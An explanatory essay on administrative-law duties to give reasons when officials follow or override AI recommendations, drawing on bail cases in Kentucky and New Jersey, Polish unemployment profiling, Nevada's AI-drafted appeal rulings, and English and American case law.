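# Duties to Give Reasons for Following and for Overriding AI Recommendations in Government

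## AI recommendations, official decisions and the duty to give reasons

Public authorities increasingly use AI systems that recommend a decision and leave an official to make it. The recommendation may be a score, a category, a proposed outcome or a draft letter. The official sees it before deciding whether to follow or override it. Some rules require the official to write down reasons for overriding the recommendation, some for following it, and some for both.

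A benefits officer might review a disability claim that an AI system has marked "refuse". After reading in the doctor's letter that the claimant's condition comes and goes, the officer suspects that the system weighed only the answers on the form. To grant the claim, the officer must write a justification that a supervisor will read, whereas refusing it takes one click. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, the officer can point out that the system recommended it.

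This officer works with decision support, in which a person decides after seeing the system's output, whereas under full automation the output is the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements: no algorithm, a prediction shown to the official, a prediction with a recommended action, and a rule that decides the case without the official. A duty to give reasons for following or overriding only makes sense where there is a recommendation, so it concerns officials who see a recommended action, or a score that everyone in the office reads as one.

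Turning a prediction into a recommendation involves a policy choice that is easy to miss. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law recommending that judges release defendants without money bail if a checklist put their risk at low or moderate. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of the state's 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. The risk predictions would have been the same with either cut-off, so the state's choice of 14 was a policy decision about how lenient to be, which judges received as a recommendation.

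Nobody publishes a count of officials in the benefits officer's position. The closest substitute is the US federal inventory of AI uses for 2025, which lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these uses as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo by the White House budget office (OMB), applies this label to AI that could have significant impacts when deployed and requires agencies to adopt minimum risk management practices for such AI.

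Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory as having reached deployment or a pilot. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the rise probably reflects better reporting and a jump in NASA's list, as well as new uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses, and the inventory does not cover state and local offices, which run much of the American benefits system. Some uses labelled "high-impact" do not recommend decisions about people, such as a call-centre voicebot in the Veterans Affairs entries.

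### What reasons are for

In administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, a duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to explain why it reached its decision. The duty is not universal, and the Supreme Court of Canada described it in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) as varying with context. Courts tend to require written reasons where the people concerned have a right to take part in the process, where an adverse decision would seriously affect an individual, or where there is a right of appeal. A refused disability claim would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

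Judges in different countries see much the same three purposes in the duty to give reasons. The first is to improve officials' thinking. In the Canadian court's view, drafting reasons pushes officials to "more carefully examine their own thinking". The second is to make review possible, since an appeal body cannot test a rationale it cannot see. The third is to show respect for the person affected, who learns that somebody considered their arguments and may accept an unfavourable result more readily for knowing why it was reached. Caputo (2026) adds in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that reasons and records let non-expert judges oversee expert agencies without redoing the agencies' work. Caputo also thinks that these requirements have piled up until they cause a great deal of delay and defensive documentation.

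Formulaic reasons use standard wording that satisfies the duty without showing that anyone considered the case, and they serve none of these purposes. For example, an official in the benefits office could write "I have reviewed the recommendation and agree with it" in every file.

An English planning case shows why a legal system might want reasons mainly from people who depart from advice. Cambridge City Football Club wanted to build a stadium on protected Green Belt land. A planning officer wrote a detailed report recommending refusal. The council's committee approved the scheme anyway, giving no reasons and referring only to that report. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Thinking about reasons again* (2017), Lord Justice Elias found a duty to give reasons in the particular circumstances because the committee had disagreed with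 its officer, gone against the development plan, and allowed building in the Green Belt. The blog notes that if the committee had accepted a favourable report, a reader could have found its reasons there.

There is a respectable argument for requiring less explanation from officials who follow a recommendation, since they can adopt their adviser's reasons, but it depends on the adviser having given some. A planning officer's report weighs the considerations on each side, and an objector can challenge it line by line. If a benefits officer sees only the word "refuse" on a screen, there are no reasons for the officer to adopt or for the claimant to challenge.

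### Two causes of over-reliance

Suppose the officer refuses the claim and the system was wrong. This could have happened in two quite different ways, and the file may look the same in both.

In the first case, the officer never opened the doctor's letter. This is automation bias, which means relying on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the idea to research on cockpit crews and separates two errors that the bias produces. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and a commission error occurs when a person acts on bad advice. Refusing the claim would be a commission error. Heavy workloads and output that is hard to check make the bias more likely. It is a failure of attention, and the officer sincerely believes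 that the decision is right. It is unclear how common the bias is in government offices, since the first study in a public administration setting did not find it.

In the second case, the officer read the letter, thought the claimant probably qualified, and refused anyway because refusing was safer for them. This is defensive deference, which means following a recommendation because doing so protects the official, even when the official doubts it. The officer paid attention but had bad incentives.

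Defensive decisions are much older than AI. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, define them as choosing a second-best option to protect oneself instead of the option one thinks best for the organisation. Their standard example is a manager who has already decided but hires consultants to have someone to blame. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5, with four in five managers admitting to at least one and 17% saying at least half. These are self-reports from managers who chose to answer, and the decisions had nothing to do with AI, but people seem more likely to under-report defensive decisions than to invent them. The Italian legal scholars Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, use their title phrase for the wider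 pattern of officials acting, or failing to act, for fear of personal loss.

The best evidence on whether an algorithm provides the same cover as a consultant comes from Kentucky. Judges there could already see defendants' risk levels before the 2011 law, so a recommendation derived mechanically from those levels gave them no new information. If recommendations work only by informing people, bail decisions should not have changed. Albright compared cases just below the cut-off with cases just above it, before and after the law, and corrected for the roughly one case in five in which judges had not been using the risk level. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 30 to 40% in the marginal cases.

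Albright reads this as consistent with lower liability for judges, because a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation shares the blame if the release goes badly. This doesn't prove that motive, since the recommendation came from the legislature and some judges may have just done what the legislature wanted. The law also required judges to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words over the phone ("flight risk") were enough. That seems a small burden to explain so large a change.

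A second American study supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Inattention is a poor explanation for behaviour that changes with the electoral calendar. Both studies concern bail, where a release that goes wrong can make the news, so their findings may apply less well to a benefits office, where decisions attract less publicity.

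The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not address the other. Smaller caseloads, or training on the system's typical mistakes, could help an officer who is not looking, but not one who saw the problem and refused anyway. The second officer needs to face different consequences for an override, for example from a supervisor who does not treat every one as an offence, but that change would not help an officer who never opened the letter.

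The line between the two is blurred. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from above can make reliance "both socially and cognitively rational". An officer with forty files to close by the end of the day may stop reading letters because there is no reward for reading them, so the officer has an incentive to be inattentive. The useful test is whether the official had a doubt when deciding, but case files almost never record this.

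### Four outcomes and unequal blame

An official can follow or override, and the recommendation can be right or wrong.

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The official followed it** | Correct decision; nobody asks about it | Wrong decision; the official can point to the system |
| **The official overrode it** | Wrong decision, taken against advice on the record | Correct decision; usually little credit |

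Two of these outcomes are errors that may harm the public equally but affect the official differently. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The organisation loses c whenever a risky decision goes badly, whatever the system recommended. The official also loses c, or c + Δ if the system had recommended the safe option. The extra Δ is the personal penalty for going against advice and being wrong. Officials will therefore sometimes follow a recommendation when their own information points the other way, and the decision then loses the benefit of what they knew.

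The model assumes Δ and does not measure it, but the reasons for assuming it are familiar from any large organisation. Bad outcomes lead to audits, and an auditor who knows the outcome will look for the point where somebody departed from the recommendation. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

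Blame is also unequal because some mistakes are easier to see than others. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face scrutiny, because nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, an audit can reveal that the benefits officer wrongly granted a claim, while a wrong refusal comes to light mostly if the claimant complains. An officer who grants a claim marked "refuse" therefore risks blame both for departing from the advice and for making the kind of mistake that auditors look for. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, changes this balance somewhat because it helps reveal wrong refusals.

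Following an AI recommendation does not always protect staff from blame either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight, a legal requirement that a person be able to understand, check and reject a system's output, can turn front-line staff into scapegoats for errors that began with vendors and agency heads. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) describe how employees lose practical influence over decisions but remain responsible for them. Where an office punishes staff for failing to catch the system's mistakes, defensive deference protects them less. Whether staff are more likely to be blamed for following or for overriding a recommendation depends on the office, and it can change after one scandal.

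None of this means that officials should override more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), an earlier study of bail, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Unequal blame is a problem because it makes the choice depend on the official's exposure to blame rather than on the case.

### Three duties

An override-only duty requires officials to give written reasons when they override an AI recommendation, but not when they follow it. An adoption duty requires them to justify following the recommendation. A symmetric duty requires reasons of comparable quality whether they follow or override it.

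The benefits officer in the opening example works under an override-only duty. That duty has a sensible purpose, given how often overrides are wrong, but it adds work and a paper trail to the choice that already carries more blame. An adoption duty would make the officer explain the refusal, and the explanation would have to mention the doctor's letter or conspicuously omit it. That might prompt an inattentive officer to open the letter. A frightened officer has already read it, and could still write two cursory sentences and refuse. A symmetric duty makes the paperwork equal, but overriding still carries more blame unless whoever reads the reasons is as ready to question a wrong decision that followed the system as one that went against it.

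## Rules that require reasons only for overriding

Courts and welfare offices have worked under rules similar to the one for the hypothetical benefits officer, who must justify a grant but not a refusal. These rules differ in how much the official must write and who reads it, and following the recommendation sometimes requires paperwork too.

### New Jersey: explaining a departure to an appeal court

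Since January 2017, New Jersey judges have relied mainly on release without money bail, and they receive a recommendation about each defendant. As the Supreme Court of New Jersey described in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a pretrial services officer runs a scoring tool after an arrest. The tool uses nine factors, such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, to give the defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court and another for the risk of committing a new crime. A second step turns the scores into a recommendation, but first-degree robbery, carjacking and a dozen other charges produce a recommendation against release whatever the scores are. Hassan Travis, one of the two defendants in the case, had no criminal record and the lowest possible score on both scales, but the recommendation was against releasing him because the charge was robbery.

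The judge reads the recommendation, hears the prosecution and the defence, and decides. *Section 2A:162-23* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) requires a judge whose order on release or its conditions is contrary to the recommendation to explain why in the document that authorises the release. The defendant receives that document, and an appeal court can read it. The section does not set a length or a standard for the explanation.

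Judges cannot ignore the duty. In one early case, a trial judge departed from a recommendation to detain without explaining why in writing. The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *State v. Baker* (2017), sent the case back for a written explanation but did not order the judge to decide again. The penalty for giving no reasons was therefore mild, and it let the judge write them months after making the order, which does little to improve the judge's thinking.

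The imbalance between following and overriding is also smaller than it looks. Under *Section 2A:162-21* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023), every pretrial detention order must include written findings of fact and a written statement of reasons, whatever the tool recommended. The two sections together produce this pattern:

| | The tool recommended release | The tool recommended against release |
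|---|---|---|
| **The judge releases** | No explanation on the recommended conditions; an explanation on different ones | Explanation |
| **The judge detains** | Written findings and reasons | Written findings and reasons |

The judge in *Baker* had to write an explanation either way. The only order that needs no explanation is release on the recommended conditions. If the duty to explain influences judges at all, it encourages them to order release, which state law already presumes for nearly every charge. The benefits officer's rule encourages refusing people money they may be owed. The same kind of duty can therefore favour or harm the person affected, depending on what the system tends to recommend.

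A New Jersey court rule also once made it easier for judges to justify following a recommendation against release, by letting them treat it as sufficient evidence for detention. An appeal panel upheld Travis's detention partly because the trial judge had followed the recommendation. In *Mercedes*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey revised the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. Wisconsin's highest court had already limited reliance on risk scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

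How often New Jersey judges override the tool's recommendations is harder to establish. In 2017 prosecutors asked for detention in 19,366 of the 44,319 cases in which a defendant faced a complaint-warrant, the kind of charge that starts this process. Judges held hearings on 14,016 of those requests and denied 42.6% of them. These figures show that judges were willing to release people whom a prosecutor wanted to detain, but they do not give an override rate because they do not include what the tool recommended in each case.

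### Poland: a logged change and a typed justification

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could not use any of the regular employment programmes, and most of them got no support at all, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They had no right to appeal against the profile, and some did not know they had been assigned a profile.

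A counsellor produced the profile in an interview, using a form with 24 questions. The computer answered eight of them from recorded data such as age, education and length of unemployment, and the counsellor chose answers to the rest from fixed lists that the unemployed person could not see. The software then added up the points and assigned a profile. The counsellor could accept it without writing anything more, but had to type a justification into the system to change it. The system logged the change, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also warned that it registered all changes of profile.

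Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of them (49.3%) had done so at least once, so most knew the option existed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute counsellors' reluctance to make changes partly to the justification requirement, because writing a justification took time and might attract the ministry's attention.

Counsellors in these offices had little time to write justifications. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and by that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. A justification that took two minutes to type would have made the interview more than a third longer. The figures don't show the effect of this burden separately from that of the fear of inspection, because writing a justification brought both.

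The required justification was one of several obstacles to overriding the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to correct it. They found that their reluctance depended on policy and on how each office was organised. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds professional and technological factors. Removing the text box would probably have raised the override rate, but nobody knows by how much, because the system never ran without it.

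Staff could also avoid the duty. The 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score was. HIIG describes staff who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. A counsellor who chooses answers to get a particular result has no need to override it, and the log then records that the counsellor agreed with the computer. The duty to write reasons applied only to the last step, not to the earlier and less visible judgements, and it may have encouraged staff to use them.

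Overrides did not always favour the unemployed person. The ministry told counsellors in its training material that they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers, which made suspicion of the claimant an officially approved ground for overriding. A typed justification could at least have exposed weak suspicions if anyone outside the ministry had been able to read it.

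In the Polish government's evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the profiling tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law introducing the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government abandoned the system a year later.

### Nevada: sign, or disagree and be investigated

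Nevada uses generative AI to draft whole rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. A referee, who is a state employee, hears the evidence in each appeal and issues a written decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the state's plan in 2024. A Google system would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee would sign and issue the draft if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

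The ruling contains reasons whether the referee follows or overrides the AI, so this is not strictly a duty to give reasons only for overriding. But a referee who follows the AI can sign reasons it drafted, while one who overrides it has to write new reasons and then wait for an investigation. For a tired referee with many appeals to decide, that is much the same burden as the benefits officer's text box.

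There is good reason to investigate disagreements, because a department that has just bought an AI system needs to find out where it goes wrong, and referees' objections are an easy way to learn this. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, describes referees' decisions and feedback as a way to refine the system. Referees may not mind an investigation of the software, but they may mind one that could end with a manager asking why they rejected a good draft. The published plan does not specify which kind of investigation it would be.

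The time savings create pressure as well. The department's director expected the system to cut the time needed to write some decisions from several hours to five minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that this "only happens if the review is very cursory". Figures published later partly support her. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, human review can add 10 to 30 minutes to the system's five, while a decision without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A careful referee could still save a lot of time on a complicated appeal, but would lose time on the simplest ones.

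A missed mistake may also be hard to correct, because a Nevada court that reviews an appeal decision cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the referee signs a draft that contains an invented fact, the claimant may be unable to have it corrected in court.

The system arrived later than planned. The department claimed in its award entry that the system had already reduced turnaround times by up to 75%. That figure can hardly describe routine use, because The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, which was still weeks away. In tests, the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents in an appeal. The director said the department had fixed both problems.

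By September 2026 the department was using AI in appeals, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said no one had reviewed cases in which the system had failed or automation bias might have occurred. A legislative committee has asked for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, which lawmakers will consider in the session beginning in February 2027. The committee's chair said lawmakers had heard of people who could not reach a human during their appeal. It is unclear whether the 2024 plan to investigate disagreements survived, since The Nevada Independent's account of the new process mentions the referee's signature but no investigation. The override rate is also unknown.

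### Two older rules, with advisers who give reasons

American law had override-only duties long before governments bought AI systems, and two of them show the idea working under better conditions.

The first example comes from federal sentencing. The US Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the offence and the defendant's record. Judges must calculate the range but may go outside it. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), Victor Rita asked for less than the range because of his health, his military service and the danger he might face in prison. The judge gave him 33 months, the bottom of the range, and said little about why. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge who simply applies the guidelines may not need to give a long explanation, because the judge can rely on the Commission's reasoning.

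*Gall v. United States*, decided later the same year, concerned a judge who departed from the recommended range. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, but he left the drug ring voluntarily and built a law-abiding life before prosecutors charged him. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. The judge gave him probation and explained at length why prison would serve no purpose. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence too, and said that a major departure from the guidelines needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Federal law still requires judges to state in open court why they imposed a sentence, even when they follow the recommendation.

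The other rule is in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for air pollutants, and an independent committee of scientists advises it. If the agency proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from the committee's recommendation, it must explain the difference. It can override the committee if its explanation holds up in court. In 2006 the agency kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeal court sent the limit back to the agency in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009) because the agency had not adequately explained why that limit was strict enough. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same court accepted the agency's explanation for a health-based ozone limit looser than the committee had advised.

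In both settings the adviser gives its own reasons, as the English planning officer did. The Commission publishes the reasons for its guidelines, and the scientific committee sends the agency a written assessment of the evidence. Polish counsellors who accepted a profile had no such reasons to adopt and could not have said why it was right, because their ministry refused to disclose how the algorithm worked until a court ordered it to in 2016.

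The officials were also in a much stronger position to override than the Polish counsellor, who had about five minutes and whose ministry might be checking the log. Federal judges have life tenure, and the EPA has scientists and lawyers who can spend months on a single explanation. Federal judges sentence outside the guidelines in a large share of cases, so a duty to explain overrides does not always suppress them.

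### The case for explaining only overrides

The Polish and Nevada examples make these duties look worse than they are. There are good reasons to require officials to explain why they override a recommendation, and some of those reasons also support not requiring an explanation from officials who follow one.

Consistency is the most obvious justification for these rules. Two people with the same condition should not get different answers because their files went to different officers. Before Poland introduced profiling, its policymakers complained that access to employment programmes depended on arbitrary decisions and varied from one area to another. Giving officials recommendations from the same system reduces this variation only if they mostly follow them, and requiring reasons for overriding discourages officials from doing so on a whim.

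Letting officials override recommendations freely can also reintroduce bias. In an earlier paper on Kentucky's bail law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that among otherwise similar moderate-risk defendants, judges were more likely to override the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also changed their decisions more in response to the law than judges in counties with larger Black populations. Racial gaps grew because judges departed unevenly from a recommendation that was the same for both groups. A record of overrides lets an auditor find a pattern like this.

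The reasons Kentucky judges gave added little to that record, since a judge can call almost anyone a "flight risk". Albright found the disparity by comparing thousands of decisions, and reading the reasons one by one would probably not have revealed it.

Some overrides are simply mistakes. A 2023 bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether judges' overrides of an algorithm helped. This is hard to measure because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behaviour of people released by lenient judges therefore helped to estimate what those detained by strict judges would have done. The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that most judges made overrides that were no more accurate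 than random ones.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study's evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking recent events. This is a problem for a simple override-only duty, because it burdens good and bad overrides equally. If the burden is mostly typing and worry, it may discourage careful judges as much as careless ones. A duty can do better if somebody competent reads the reasons, because that reader can tell a specific reason, such as "the tool counted a charge that was not yet pending", from a generic one, such as "flight risk".

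Such a reader can find errors in both the recommendation and the judge's reasoning, as happened with Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the New Jersey case. The tool recommended against release on two sets of charges, one for a shooting and one for drugs. The trial judge refused to detain him and explained why in some detail, so the Supreme Court of New Jersey could review the explanation point by point. The judge was right that the tool should not have counted the shooting as a pending charge in the drug case. But he had treated two drug convictions as one, given too little weight to nine missed court appearances, and discounted evidence because he doubted an informant, a question that does not normally arise at that stage. The court sent the case back. An appeal court would have had trouble finding any of these errors if the judge had released Mercedes without giving reasons.

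A final argument for these rules is that they save supervisors' time. If officials follow most recommendations and must explain every decision, most explanations will be for following, and many will be dull. A supervisor who can read only a few explanations a week may learn more from the overrides, where the official's decision differed from the recommendation and at least one of the two was wrong. This argument is strongest where the recommendations are usually right and somebody checks that they are. It is weak where nobody checks, because cases in which officials followed wrong recommendations then go unreviewed.

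### What a low override rate cannot prove

Poland's 0.58% override rate does not prove that counsellors were afraid of the ministry or had stopped thinking, because they should have left more than 99% of the profiles unchanged if that many were right.

An override rate is hard to interpret without an independent measure of how often the recommendation is wrong. Nevada's contract with Google provides a rough one, since it required the system to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. If the system only just meets that standard, about 100 of its drafts in 1,000 appeals will be wrong, and referees who catch every error and make none of their own will override 10% of the time. Referees who overrode at the Polish rate would reject about six drafts and sign at least 94 wrong decisions. A low rate would then be good evidence of over-reliance, but it would not show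 whether the referees had missed the errors or had seen them and signed anyway.

Nobody can do this calculation for Poland, because "employment potential" has no agreed right answer to check a profile against. The 44% of staff who called the tool useless may point to inaccurate profiles, but even an accurate category doesn't help a counsellor who has nothing to offer the people in it. The workarounds also make the level of agreement harder to interpret, because some of the apparent agreement came from counsellors who had chosen answers to get the result they wanted.

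High override rates are also hard to interpret. The judges whose overrides were no better than random were exercising independent judgement, but the public would have been better off if they had overridden less often.

A researcher could isolate the effect of an override-only duty by comparing similar officials with and without the duty who receive the same recommendations. None of these cases provides that comparison. Poland introduced the profiles and the typed justification together. Kentucky's law created the recommendation and the duty to give a reason at the same time, so the rise in releases that Albright measured reflects both.

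## Rules that require reasons for following

In 2008 a legal scholar proposed a duty to give reasons for following automated recommendations in American benefits hearings. Courts in Wisconsin, England and Australia have developed rules with some of the same effect, although only the Wisconsin court developed its rule for a scoring tool.

### Naming what the computer contributed

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron was concerned with people who appealed after losing benefits through a computer error. The hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Citron proposed that agencies train the officers to recognise automation bias, and that officers who rely on an automated decision be required to explain their reliance in detail, identifying the computer-generated facts or legal findings they used.

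Requiring officers to identify the findings they relied on is the most useful part of the proposal. An officer who only has to justify a refusal can write that the claimant does not meet the conditions, but one who has to name the finding might write, "I relied on the system's finding that the claimant can walk 200 metres, which comes from question 7 on the form." In the opening example, anyone who then read the doctor's letter would see that the finding left out the claimant's bad days. Refusing might then be a little less safe even for a frightened officer, who would have personally endorsed a finding that other evidence in the file contradicts. Citron was writing about automation bias, so the effect on frightened officers is a guess.

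Officers can only name findings that the system shows them. Colorado's benefits software, one of Citron's main examples, kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. A programming error may have subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that Medicaid law did not allow. An officer who had to name the rule for refusing a patient could have checked the law and found no such rule, but the software did not show which rule it had applied. Citron therefore wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of how it reached each result. She noted that some Australian systems already prompted their operators to describe their thinking.

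Citron also answered a legal objection. American courts are reluctant to examine an official's motives, and in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Supreme Court presumed that decision-makers were people of "conscience and intellectual discipline". Citron replied that imposing the duty on every hearing officer does not accuse any individual officer. She compared the duty to the warnings judges give juries about certain kinds of evidence, and noted that courts already go further when they exclude unreliable expert testimony.

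She had much less evidence that the duty would work. She appealed to administrative law's "longstanding faith in the prophylactic power of requiring explicit statements of reasons", and for the effect on automation bias she cited only a paper by the engineer Mary Cummings. The finding she cited was about operators of automated systems, whose work may have little in common with hearing an appeal. The proposal is plausible, but in 2008 nobody had shown that it would change benefits decisions.

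### Reasons that would stand without the score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with groups of past offenders. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

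In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had explained that factors other than his COMPAS risk score independently supported it. Wisconsin judges who consider a COMPAS score must now explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Wisconsin's rule is almost the reverse of Citron's proposal, which would have a hearing officer explain how the computer contributed to the decision. A Wisconsin judge must instead give a justification that would hold up without the computer. This protects defendants from a sentence that rests on a score alone, much as New Jersey's revised court rule usually prevents detention based only on a charge-based recommendation. It also gives defendants reasons they can dispute. Loomis could not examine how COMPAS worked, because its maker kept the method secret, but he could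 argue about his own record.

Under this rule, however, the score is unnecessary if the other factors fully justify the sentence, and a judge who would have chosen a different sentence without the score cannot honestly say that the other factors were enough. Judges can avoid this problem by describing the score as corroboration, as the judge in *Loomis* did. He said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. A concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* described his mention of the score as merely "in passing". At sentencing, however, he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him "as an individual who is at high risk to the community". Nobody, possibly not even the judge, can now establish what sentence he would have imposed without the score.

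The factors may not be independent of the score either. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, so a judge who cites a bad record and a high score may be counting some of the same facts twice. Nearly every defendant facing prison has committed a serious crime or has a record, so a judge who wants to follow the score will rarely lack factors to cite.

### Inquiring into the system

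English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but it does require public authorities to find out what they need to know before deciding. The leading case arose in the 1970s, when the newly elected Tameside council wanted to keep its grammar schools and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, so he could not know whether the council's decision was unreasonable.

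*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies the *Tameside* duty of inquiry to officials who receive AI recommendations. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has given people specific safeguards, including a right to human intervention, against significant decisions made solely by automated means. Those safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if the AI system heavily influenced the result. Huq argues that the duty of inquiry does cover these decisions, and that it requires officials to consider whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as the facts of the individual case. How much an authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A similar question arises for human advisers under Dutch and EU rules on expert advice.

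Huq differs from Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, over how strictly courts should enforce the duty. At present an authority largely decides for itself what to look into, as the High Court confirmed in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014). A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Craig doubts that this standard is adequate where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests, as one alternative, closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can suffice. If an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision, and a court can already quash a decision made without such information.

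Suppose the benefits office bought its system after the vendor reported 95% accuracy across all claims, and never asked how it performed on conditions that come and go. Under the existing standard, the claimant would have to show that no reasonable office could have been content with the vendor's figure. That would be hard, since 95% sounds good and the office did ask something. Under stricter review, a judge could ask more directly whether an office deciding disability claims should have wanted the missing figure. Courts can adopt Huq's approach without changing the law, but it would probably catch only the most careless authorities. Craig's would catch more of them, but judges would be second-guessing how public bodies test software.

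Either approach would affect the authority more than the officer. A single benefits officer cannot test the system, and the duty does not require the officer to write anything in the claimant's file. The authority would need to record what it had checked and why it thought the system was good enough, but it could write most of that record once and use it for thousands of claims.

### An open mind

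Officials in England must also avoid fettering their discretion, which means tying themselves so firmly to a policy or someone else's view that they no longer decide the case. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect given his legal power to decide to the agriculture minister.

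Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude that unthinking reliance on an algorithm probably breaks the rule against fettering, and may also amount to improperly handing the decision to the company that wrote the software. They found that legal concerns about automation bias had not become a major issue in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia or Canada. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, writes that American law has no rule against fettering.

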